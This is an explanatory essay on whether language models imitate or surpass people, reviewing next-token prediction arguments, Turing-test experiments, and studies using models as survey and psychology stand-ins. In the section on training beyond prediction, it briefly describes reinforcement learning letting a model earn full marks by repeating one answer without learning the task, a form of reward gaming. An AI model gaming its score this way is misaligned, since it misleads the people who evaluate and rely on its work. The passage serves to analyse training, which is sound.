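They differ mainly over what happens inside the model. Yudkowsky held that working out who is speaking, and what they will say next, is a hard inference problem. He compared it to predicting how a flint will chip, which is mostly not a matter of behaving like a flint. In the simulator view, the central skill is continuing a text the way texts of that kind usually go on.

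Another reader asked whether a model does its most useful thinking to work out what a human would say, or by predicting the words a human would use to reason. For example, a model could forecast the end of a news story directly, or it could predict the words of a person reasoning step by step about how it will end. If the second method works better, the model's ability depends more on the human reasoning in its data, and the case for a superhuman predictor is weaker.

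Writers returned to the argument in 2026. *Implications Of Predicting The Next Token*, a LessWrong post from May, links to Yudkowsky's post, and AGI Friday's example of the doctors restates his central point. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander compared models with brains. He argued that evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, but people don't think about reproduction while doing mathematics. Likewise, he argued, we can't infer what a model's thinking is like from the fact that developers train it to predict the next token.

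He cited research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will end, which requires tracking how many characters the line contains so far. The researchers found that the model represents this count as a position on a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with the length of the line by rotating the helix. A typist who breaks lines by eye presumably doesn't do this, at least consciously, though Alexander thought that the low-level workings of human brains were probably just as strange. The finding suggests that a model can match what people write without copying how they produce it, which fits Yudkowsky's premise that the imitator is a different kind of mind. But placing line breaks is a mechanical task, and a model could still reason more like a human when it predicts the words of an argument.

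### Training beyond prediction

All these arguments concern models trained only to predict text. One of the LessWrong reviewers wrote that the question had become academic by 2024 because developers were adding so many other kinds of training. *Next Token Prediction Is a Misleading Term*, a blog post from May 2026, points out that next-token prediction describes only the first stage of training, called base training or pre-training.

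After a model has learned to predict people's writing, later stages of training use reinforcement learning. The model writes a whole answer, a person or program scores it, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. The score may measure how much people like the answer or whether it passes an automatic check, such as a test of code.

Suppose that a model has exactly learned the three-move player's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that only C, the move she plays least often, wins. Developers often combine the score with a penalty for straying too far from the original distribution. The best compromise multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the score, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the factor is 20 for C and 1 for the others, the probabilities become 21%, 10% and 69%. As the penalty weakens, C's probability approaches 100%.

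Reinforcement learning can make a chess model prefer a move that almost none of the people it learned from would play. Lowering the model's temperature can't do this, because it only favours moves that were already likely. Reinforcement learning can therefore remove the mistakes that people share as well as the scattered ones, but it also makes the model imitate the player less accurately.

In November 2026 Anthropic published an algorithm for quantum computers that it had found with unreleased Claude models. thezvi reports that the algorithm solves some of the math problems behind two encryption standards faster than any previously known method, though only for keys much larger than those in use. In 2023 Yudkowsky was answering the argument that a model can't go beyond the people in its training text. That argument is now very hard to defend for current systems. His own explanation is harder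 to test, because Claude has also had reinforcement learning, and nobody knows how far a model of the same size would have got by prediction alone.

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for influencing what it is scored on. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes training on existing text as "consequence-blind", because the model can't change the text and so gains nothing by steering towards text that would be easier to predict. According to the post, this stops being true when developers train models on text that AI systems wrote, or when they use reinforcement learning, where the model's own output earns the score. A model learning to predict the list of primes is scored on whatever numbers the writer chose, but a model that earned a point for every correct line could write 3233, 53, 61 every time and get full marks without learning to factor.

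## Conversation and prose: passing for human

Whether a language model's writing passes for a person's depends on the judge. Yudkowsky predicted in the 2018 exchange, published by his institute MIRI, that an AI able to pass a strong Turing test would probably be smarter than any human on Earth. Most tests researchers have run since then are much weaker.

In Turing's original test, a machine passes if it does as well as a human impostor. His imitation game begins with a man and a woman exchanging typed messages with an interrogator, while the man pretends to be the woman. Turing proposed putting a machine in the man's place and asking whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a variant of the game, points out that the better-known figures of five minutes and 70% belong to a separate prediction about the machines of the year 2000.

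### Five minutes with a stranger

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a simpler game online, in which each judge talked to a single witness and decided whether it was a person. With the best instructions, GPT-4 convinced the judge in 49.7% of games. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, did so in 22%, and GPT-3.5 in 20%. Real people convinced the judge in only 66% of games.

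The same researchers then ran the harder version with two witnesses. They first reported it in 2025 and published it in full in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). The judge typed to a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, then had to say which was the person. A program that nobody could tell from a person would win half the games. The judges and human witnesses were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They played 1,023 games, with a median length of about four minutes and eight messages.

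Some models received only background, such as recent news, and a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others were also told to play a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which judges picked the program over the real person as the human.

| Program | Persona | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
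|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | not tested |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 17% |

The persona mattered more than the choice of model. It raised GPT-4.5's overall win rate from 36% to 73%, and without it GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. The model could already write like a shy teenager, but did not do so without being told to. Jones and Bergen found this persona by testing five prompts on seven models, so some of the knowledge of what seems human came from people.

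The persona also helps because a program in this game may pass as any person, whereas an imitator of Shusaku has to match one particular man. Jones and Bergen's instructions specified a kind of person whom a language model can easily play and judges readily believe in.

### Winning too often

If GPT-4.5 had matched the distribution of human conversation, it would have won about 50% of its games, not 73%. Reversing the judges' verdicts would have given the right answer 73% of the time, so the conversations contained plenty of evidence about which witness was the machine, but the judges misread it. They got no feedback after each round, so they had no chance to discover their mistake.

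In this report's terms, GPT-4.5 surpassed people at seeming human but did not exactly imitate them. Jones and Bergen explained that judges compare a witness with their own idea of a person and their own idea of an AI, and that a program can fit the first idea better than a real person does. They accepted that one could call this a failure of indistinguishability, but replied that some human witnesses would also beat most others. That is a fair defence of the pass, but it holds only for a judge who plays a game or two. A judge who met the same persona in twenty games would have a good chance of noticing that the same shy 19-year-old kept appearing.

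The judges' questions also made the test easier. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. In explaining their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo or a turn of phrase. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) reports a similar dependence on style for newer models. For both GPT-4 and GPT-5, statistical models could predict which text the judges would pick using only the differences in linguistic features between the human's text and the AI's.

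In Jones and Bergen's games, judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried to override the program's instructions, although careful judges may simply have been more likely to try these things. Judges were also unusually accurate when they reasoned that a witness was human because it didn't know something. To pass for human, a modern model has to hide most of its knowledge, much as Turing's machine had to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

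ELIZA's 23% reflects what the judges expected of an AI. ELIZA was neither clever nor humanlike, but it was unlike ChatGPT, and some judges chose it as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they thought an AI would never be.

### More time and other judges

Five minutes split between two conversations is very short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and a fixed length of 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. Judges exchanged a median of 22 messages with each witness and still did no better than chance against GPT-5 or LLaMa. Their age, education and knowledge of language models made no measurable difference.

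If every message gave the judge a small independent clue, longer chats should help. A judge who is right 55% of the time after 15 minutes would then be right about 69% of the time after four hours, since the strength of the evidence grows with the square root of its quantity. But more time is little use to judges who rely on the wrong clues. Against LLaMa, judges from Prolific picked the real person in 35% of the short games and 44% of the long ones. The extra minutes may have helped a little, but a gap of that size could easily be chance, and 44% is still worse than guessing.

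*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test run in Finnish. The researchers expected Finnish judges to beat the American ones, because models have seen much less Finnish than English and Finns use AI more than most Europeans. The judges got 17 verdicts right and 16 wrong, and could not decide in 3 cases. With so few verdicts, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, so they may still have been moderately good.

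Models have done worse in tests that go beyond a private typed chat. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people talked in groups that mixed humans and AI agents, and could still pick out the agents. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people listened to spoken dialogues and classified 73% correctly. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several called nearly everything human. The ability to produce human-sounding conversation evidently doesn't include the ability to recognise it.

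The strictest test anyone has agreed on was designed to settle a bet. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000, payable to the winner's chosen charity, that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), published on Kurzweil's website, outlines the rules and leaves the details to a committee. According to the rules quoted on Mantic's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, three judges will each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours per interview and 24 hours in all. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and also do well when they rank the candidates by how human they seem.

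Each judge will therefore spend about sixteen times as long with the computer as Jones and Bergen's judges did in their longer games. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled some judges in 2014, Kurzweil published his own conversation with it and did not claim the money, according to Press and Appearances' *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). On the forecasting site Metaculus, 525 people answering Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put the chance that a computer passes in time at 85%.

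### Questions for someone who has lived a life

The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that a good interrogator would always identify the machine. He described an island whose only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there decide that a machine can certainly fly if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets, bats and albatrosses all fail, because the test is for flying like a local seagull. French thought the Turing test had the same flaw, since it would reject a very intelligent machine that did not answer in a thoroughly human way.

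He then described what he called subcognitive questions, which would expose such a machine because they reveal associations below the level of conscious thought. One kind relies on timing. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just read "bread" than if they have just read "dog". The interrogator measures such differences in a group of people the day before the test, gives the same task to the two candidates, and picks as human the one whose times are closer to the group's.

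Another kind of question asks for ratings, such as how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal on a scale of 0 to 10. The name is awful because it suggests "ugly", "blob" and "bog". "Flugly" is believable for a child's teddy bear, perhaps because it also suggests "snugly" and "cuddly", but not for a glamorous film star. Dry leaves might score 4 as hiding places because people remember jumping into piles of them as children, though no dictionary mentions this. French argued that a computer could not look up such answers, that nobody could program them all in, and that only a being with human experiences, such as falling off bicycles and tasting strawberries, would give them.

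French and Yudkowsky agree that passing for human is harder than being intelligent, but for different reasons. French thought a machine would lack human experience, and that no amount of intelligence could make up for it. In the terms used for Shusaku, he thought the obstacle was data.

The dispute soon came to depend on whether text could supply the data. *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001) described a program that answered French's rating questions using statistics about which words occur near each other on 350 million web pages. French's side replied in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* that the program failed even on simple questions because it could not account for context or how the words were related. That was a good objection to counting neighbouring words, but it has much less force against language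 models, which learn to predict each word from all the text before it.

Results from actual tests partly contradict French. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies, probably because people have written so much about love and the wind on their faces. But *Cultural Competence in Context* mentions a Turing test among rock climbers in which the model knew the facts and the slang but could not talk convincingly about how climbing feels physically. Climbers presumably write less about that, and judges who climb know to ask about it.

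Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 tests on 37 AI agents with 1,916 human judges for *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026). One of the six tasks was word association, the ability French thought most revealing. As the title indicates, the gap between people and machines was narrowing, but French's critics would need more than that to say it had closed.

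French's scoring rule also has a weakness that favours the machine. He would pick the candidate whose ratings are closest to the group's average. Suppose that individual people typically differ from the average by 2 points on each question, and that a machine has learned to predict the average to within 1 point. The machine will be closer to the average than the real person is, so French's interrogator will declare it the human. Like the imitator that always plays the most likely of three moves, the machine wins by showing no individual variation.

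A better interrogator would become suspicious of anyone so typical. The machine could pick each rating at random from the range that people give, so that its answers varied as much as a person's. But a keen camper who rates pine boughs highly as mattresses will probably also rate jackets highly as blankets, and ratings picked separately would not be correlated in this way. The machine would have to invent one person and answer all hundred questions as that person.

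### A table with the right answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block tried to show that a machine with no intelligence could pass the Turing test, whereas French thought that an intelligent machine could fail it. Block imagined a team of programmers with a huge budget who write down every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one side's remarks make sense. To give that side a consistent character, they might have it answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine stores the whole list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one, and types the next line. After the judge's second remark, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

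The machine would always have a sensible reply, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers had done all the thinking. He compared it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves on to the other. The man matches a grandmaster move for move, but he needs no skill because he can copy the grandmasters' moves.

If Block is right, the containment argument is not a truth of logic, because a perfect imitator of Aunt Bertha need not have her abilities in any interesting sense, let alone abilities beyond hers. Some philosophers have disputed his reading. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argued that the machine's linguistic behaviour is what matters, not its internal processes.

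Nobody could build the table, however. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000 × 10,000 possible pairs and 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could store one string, storing every possible 20-word string would take all of them.

Most of those strings are gibberish, so the real table would be smaller. Block took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and assumed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 such sentences could then be any of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. But the machine needs only one good reply to each thing the judge might say, so the table's size depends only on the judge's 50 sentences and falls to about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries. Even for four sentences from the judge, about as many messages as a judge sent to each witness in Jones and Bergen's short games, the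 table would need 10⁶⁰ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms in the Earth.

The economical table would also be easier to detect. It gives the same reply whenever a conversation takes the same course, so two judges who followed the same script and compared transcripts would find them identical, whereas Aunt Bertha would phrase things differently the second time.

Block knew that such a large table could not be built, but answered that he needed only a logical possibility because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. The table's size is decisive, however, when we ask what is harder to build. Almost every conversation of more than a few sentences is new, so an imitator cannot rely on stored replies. It needs a general method for working out new ones, and its abilities lie in that method.

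How much ability an AI needs to pass for human depends on the judge. Block noticed that ordinary people misread questions, get bored and wander off the subject, and suggested that a modest lookup table combined with ELIZA's tricks might do as well in the Turing test as most people. ELIZA's main trick was to search for key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it asked what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Its inventor's secretary once asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

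### Prose and the people who can spot it

Someone reading an article can't question its author, but has far more text to examine than a judge in a chat and no time limit. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people compared real online discussions among several users with discussions written by a model. They identified the real ones 61% of the time, somewhat better than guessing. Llama 3 70B fooled them more often than GPT-4o did, and the length of the discussion had no significant effect.

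Some readers are much better than that. In 2025, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked people to sort 300 non-fiction articles into human and AI-written ones. When five people who often used language models for their own writing voted on each article, without any training, the majority was wrong about only one. In Jones and Bergen's chats, by contrast, familiarity with chatbots had made no difference. An article of several hundred words gives an experienced reader many more chances to recognise a model's habits than a few casual messages do, and a model told to write an article is not trying to sound like a teenager.

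Programs can also tell short AI-written texts from human ones. In 2025, Nicolò Pagan and colleagues had nine openly available language models write replies imitating users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, then trained a classifier to separate the imitations from real replies. It was right 70% to 80% of the time. Larger models were no more convincing than smaller ones, and models trained to follow instructions were less convincing than versions that had only learned to predict text. If the models had failed for lack of ability, the larger ones should have done better.

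The classifier is 75% accurate on a single reply, but most accounts post more than once. If its mistakes on different replies were independent, a majority vote over eleven replies by one account would be right about 97% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some people write like machines and the mistakes are therefore unlikely to be fully independent. Judges of Go players also become more accurate when they see more games.

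### Copying one author

An experiment by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, also from 2025, seems to contradict the claim that exact imitation is hard. They had graduates of creative writing programmes and three leading AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers then compared the passages in pairs, without knowing which were written by AI. When the models worked only from a prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human writers' passages, both for closeness to the author's style and for quality. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT by continuing its training on individual authors' complete works. The experts now preferred the model's passages on both counts, by a wide margin for style.

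The best AI-text detectors flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Chakrabarty and colleagues traced much of the change in readers' preferences to the loss of habits such as piling up clichés. Training on the books mostly removed habits that the model had picked up in earlier training and showed it many of one writer's choices. It gave the model no general new ability that would explain these results. An author of ten novels leaves perhaps 800,000 words, while Shusaku's 890 games contain about 90,000 of his own moves.

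But the experiment compared the model's imitations with other people's, not with the authors' own writing. In it, a machine surpassed trained writers at imitating a third person, but a reader can prefer one copy to another and still see immediately that neither is the original. A direct test would compare the model's pages with the author's own unpublished ones. Even then, 450 words test little beyond sentence style. A devoted reader would need something much longer to judge whether the author would have chosen to tell the same story and leave out the same things.

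Passing as human is also easier than passing as a particular author. The detectors only had to decide whether a machine wrote a passage, so a competent passage in no particular author's style could pass. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore have good evidence against the view that machine prose will always be detectable, but weaker evidence that anyone can reproduce a given novelist's writing. All three of these 2025 studies used models that are now old, and the percentages may be higher or lower with newer ones.

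### Small talk before theorems

In chess, machines surpassed people long before they could imitate them, but in conversation the order was different. Judges were already picking GPT-4.5 over real people as the human in 2025, while AI systems did not solve major open problems in mathematics or find results like Anthropic's quantum algorithm until 2026.

Neither GPT-4.5 nor LLaMa-3.1-405B could have done work of that kind. They passed for human in short chats without being smarter than every human on Earth, or than most people at many things. This shows that a weak judge removes nearly all of the difficulty Yudkowsky was talking about, but it does not refute him, because he had a strong test in mind.

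Whether machines imitate people before surpassing them also depends on the skill being compared. Machines were better than people at arithmetic and chess decades before they could keep up a chat about someone's weekend, and they learned to chat before they could do original mathematics. Surpassing human ability in a board game is a single event because there is one score, but conversation draws on hundreds of abilities, which machines have acquired at very different times.

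The Kapor–Kurzweil test would be much closer to the one in Yudkowsky's prediction, but it comes too late to be a good check of that prediction if a current model takes part. A model that already does research mathematics might pass because of such abilities or without using them. We would learn more if it failed, since that would mean a machine could outdo people at one of the hardest things they do and still not pass as human for two hours. The cleanest experiment would be to put an old model through the same interviews. If LLaMa-3.1-405B could pass as human for two hours with a determined judge, passing a strong test would not require superhuman intelligence.

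## Surveys and experiments: AI models as stand-ins for people

Researchers who use AI models in place of survey respondents can ask real people the same questions and compare the answers, which a judge in a Turing test cannot do. They mainly use the models to try out questionnaires and experiments cheaply before paying people to take part. A model that gave wiser answers than the public would not serve this purpose, because it has to reproduce people's prejudices, mistakes and lapses of memory.

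### How often people agree with themselves

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, studied 1,052 American adults. Each spent about two hours telling an AI voice interviewer about their life. They then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview transcript and asked it to predict that person's answers. Two weeks later, the participants repeated everything except the interview.

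In the first version of the study, participants repeated their own survey answers about 81% of the time, and the models matched the original answers about 69% of the time. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a normalised score of 0.85. Models given only a participant's demographic details scored about 0.70, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026).

A score of 0.85 is only 0.10 higher than a program would get by giving everyone the most common answer to each question, without using any information about the individual. In the revised version of the study, that program would have matched 59.3% of participants' answers, and participants repeated 79.5% of their own. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the program's score of 0.75.

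Scores can exceed 1 because a person's second answer is as noisy as the first, which puts self-consistency below the noise ceiling. A program that always guessed the favourite move of the player with three moves would score 1.3. The original models scored 1.05 on the question of whether participants' mothers had worked while the participants were growing up.

Park and colleagues have since rebuilt the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and now present the raw figures first. They left out 27 questions that the interviewer had asked in almost the same words. The table also shows how much answers varied between people, measured by the standard deviation on questions whose answers have a natural order.

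| Method | Same answer as the person | Spread of answers (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 with demographic details | 60.4% | 0.70 |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% | 0.84 |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.87 |
| Decision trees with other survey answers and demographic details | 72.6% | 0.85 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

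Demographic details added almost nothing to accuracy, but the interview added nine percentage points. The transcripts contain the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript at random, accuracy fell only to 67.1%.

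Decision trees, a standard statistical method with no understanding of language, did as well as one of the strongest AI models. They had the advantage of being trained on other participants' answers to the questions they were predicting. Even so, the result suggests that information about people matters more here than general ability.

### Digital twins and new questions

Researchers call a model of one person a digital twin. Olivier Toubia and colleagues published Twin-2K-500, a dataset for building digital twins, with 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins built from this dataset had an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 after normalising.

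For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and asked the participants' digital twins the same questions. They measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83.

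The twins averaged 0.748 across the new studies, while random answers scored 0.629. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734. A model with only demographic details scored 0.746, which was not significantly below the twins' score, so by this measure the 500 answers added almost nothing.

They helped more with predicting how people differ from one another. Across participants, the correlation between a twin's answers and the person's averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographic details alone. Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, but calculated them across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure just by predicting which questions most people answer with high numbers. When Park and colleagues compared people within each economic game, their original models' correlation was only 0.09.

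The two studies disagree about whether a rich record of a person helps. Peng and colleagues used an older model, which may explain part of the difference. The rest probably comes from the questions, since the interviews in Park's study covered much of the same ground as the survey, while Peng's twins faced new situations. The results of Park's economic games support this explanation. The average error was 0.29 of the scale for predictions based on the interview and survey answers, 0.27 for those based on demographic details, and 0.28 for a program that always predicted the average choice. The participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. As with individual chess players, a record of someone's past behaviour helps only as far as it is relevant to the new situation.

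### Averages and effects

When researchers want only the average opinion of a group, the twins' errors only partly cancel out, because all the twins run on the same model and share its errors. The twins' average answer to a question was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the real average. Peng and colleagues calculated that about ten real people would give an equally good estimate. Park's best simulations from Opus 5.5 were off by 0.16 standard deviations, which by the same calculation makes them about as accurate as a sample of 40 people.

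Predicting the full distribution of a group's answers is harder than predicting the average. In *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for this task, the best model scored 40.8 out of 100.

Models are better at predicting which experiments will have large effects. Across the five experiments in Park's study, the correlation between simulated and real effect sizes was 0.92 when Opus 5.5 had the fullest information. But five experiments are very few, and correcting an error in the analysis lowered the corresponding figure for the original models from 0.98 to 0.68.

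The simulated effects were also about five times too large. Researchers usually measure an effect as the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation within them, so answers that vary too little make it look bigger. This low variation accounted for a little over a third of the exaggeration. The number of participants an experiment needs falls with the square of the effect size, so a researcher who planned a study from these simulations would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people needed.

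### Too uniform, and not quite too rational

Without any information about the person, Opus 5.5 gave the same answer all 200 times on 83% of the survey questions. With an interview, it repeated its own answers 96% of the time, while people repeated theirs 80% of the time.

Some of this uniformity comes from trying to match each person's answer, which rewards always giving the most likely one, as with the player who has three moves. The decision trees, which lack a language model's peculiarities, produced only 0.85 times the real spread, about the same as Opus 5.5 with an interview.

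The simulated people's opinions were also too strongly correlated. The average strength of the correlation between two survey answers was 0.12 among participants, 0.21 in the best simulations and 0.36 in those based on demographic details. One participant was a Republican who agreed with his party on immigration but supported abortion rights and legal marijuana. A simulation based on a few facts about him would probably miss that combination.

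Peng and colleagues listed excessive rationality as one of five distortions in their twins, but it fits only some of the results in Park's games. One game let players pay into a common fund that returned 50 cents to the contributor for each dollar, so a purely selfish player would pay nothing. People paid in 74% of their money and the simulations 54% to 61%. But in the prisoner's dilemma, where betraying the other player pays better, simulations based on demographic details cooperated 98% of the time and people 64%. Without any information about a person, the model put half its money into the fund and always cooperated. The simulations seem to have stayed close to those defaults, whether or not the defaults were rational.

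Models also have different biases from people. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which models did not share people's tendency to agree with survey statements, and reacted to wording changes that don't affect people. In a small check for *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), reordering the options changed 14% of the answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 23% of those from the smaller Haiku 4.5.

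### Centaur

Surveys measure opinions, but psychologists also want to know how people learn and make decisions over many steps. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a model called Centaur to predict this behavior. They transcribed 160 experiments into plain text, covering 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. They then took an open language model, Llama 3.1 70B, added parameters amounting to 0.15% of its size, and trained these to predict each choice from everything the participant had seen and done so far.

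The researchers left a tenth of the participants out of the training data. On these people's choices, Centaur's average penalty was about 0.63 bits, compared with 0.84 for the original Llama and 0.81 for models that psychologists designed for particular tasks. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

Centaur also did better than its rivals on experiments it had not trained on. One was a familiar task with a story about magic carpets instead of spaceships. In another, participants chose among three options instead of the two in the nearest training experiments. Centaur's penalty on that experiment was 0.61 bits, against 1.41 for the psychologists' model, which transferred badly. On logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training, Centaur's penalty was 2.4 bits and Llama's was 2.8. The problems came from the American law school admission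 test, and if the experiment kept the exam's five options, random guessing would have had a penalty of only 2.3 bits.

In all these tests, Centaur predicted one choice at a time and was then given the person's actual choice. Binz and colleagues also had it complete three kinds of experiment by itself. In one, a repeated choice between two slot machines, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored the less familiar machine about as much as they did.

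In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) got worse results when Centaur made its own choices than when it predicted people's. They gave an example of how a model can predict people well without behaving like them. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the machines swap after 50 rounds. People notice and switch after a few losses. A program that predicts each choice by repeating the person's last one will be right almost every time, but if it plays by itself, it may never switch.

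Centaur behaved somewhat like that program. It predicted choices in this task better than Llama did, but when it played on its own it adapted less after the swap, and in some runs it never changed machine. The comparison data came from a simple learning model rather than from people, which weakens this result. Namazova and colleagues also repeated the slot machine task in which Binz and colleagues had found a close match. Using human data, they found that Centaur, unlike people, did not choose the better machine more often as a game went on. The two teams looked at different statistics, so both findings may be right. Centaur was also worse than a specialised model at both predicting and playing a card-sorting test outside its training.

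In the slot machine task, the predictor keeps correcting its errors from the person's record, so predicting is easy and acting like a person is hard. The reverse is true of Yudkowsky's list of primes, where a typical line is easy to write but hard to predict.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses an experiment's instructions. They took the four tasks it predicted best and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always press J. Centaur's predictions got worse but were still better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks. On two tasks, it outperformed those models even when given only the earlier choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a participant tends to repeat or alternate choices.

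The test with the false instruction is less damaging to Centaur than it looks, because the text still showed a participant who did not always press J, and a good predictor should ignore an instruction that the person was evidently not following. The results with only the earlier choices are better evidence that Centaur gets much of its accuracy from people's tendency to repeat themselves.

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested whether Centaur has human limits. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, it could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and Bowers got it to give reaction times of one millisecond. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), other models still got nearly everything right when told to act like people with limited memory. Similarly, the simulated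 pupils could do sums that the real child could not.

Centaur's makers do not seem to have published a formal reply. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that they had not answered its questions about a critical study before publication. Their original paper presented Centaur as a first step towards a unified theory of the mind and expressed the hope that others would use it to try out experiments before recruiting people. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) supports that use, arguing that such models often produce data that is hard to distinguish from people's, but adds that researchers must keep checking the models against new human data.

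### Whether stronger models imitate better

More capable models match individual people's answers somewhat more often. Park and colleagues gave the same interviews with 50 participants to a series of OpenAI models, and accuracy rose by 5 percentage points between GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-6.1 Sol (2026), to about 70%. Opus 5.5 was equally accurate. The participants matched their own answers 80% of the time.

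Their comparison of GPT-4o and Opus 5.5, both working from interviews, shows what else changed.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Opus 5.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same survey answer as the person | 66% | 69% | 80% |
| Same answer when asked twice | 79% | 96% | 80% |
| Spread of survey answers | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Size of experimental effects | 3.3 times too large | 5.2 times too large | 1 |

GPT-4o was about as consistent as a person, while Opus 5.5 was far more consistent. When Park and colleagues corrected for this random variation, the two models did equally well on the survey, which means that much of Opus 5.5's advantage came from its consistency. Consistency helps a model produce the same output as a person, but Opus 5.5 was worse than GPT-4o at producing the same distribution, on both spread and the size of effects.

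Other studies from 2026 also found that more capable models were little better at simulating people. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, smaller models often beat larger ones, and the best of the twelve at simulating attitudes was GPT-4.1-Nano, a very small model. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the differences between demographic groups more than Haiku 4.5 did. GPT-5.4 was no better than less advanced models at imitating the limits of human memory. The main exception is *SimBench*, where larger models better predicted groups' answers.

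Letting a model reason for longer did not help in *SimBench*. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), which simulated shoppers, telling the model to write out its reasoning made the results worse. The researchers suggested that doing so commits the model to one justification, which narrows the range of its answers.

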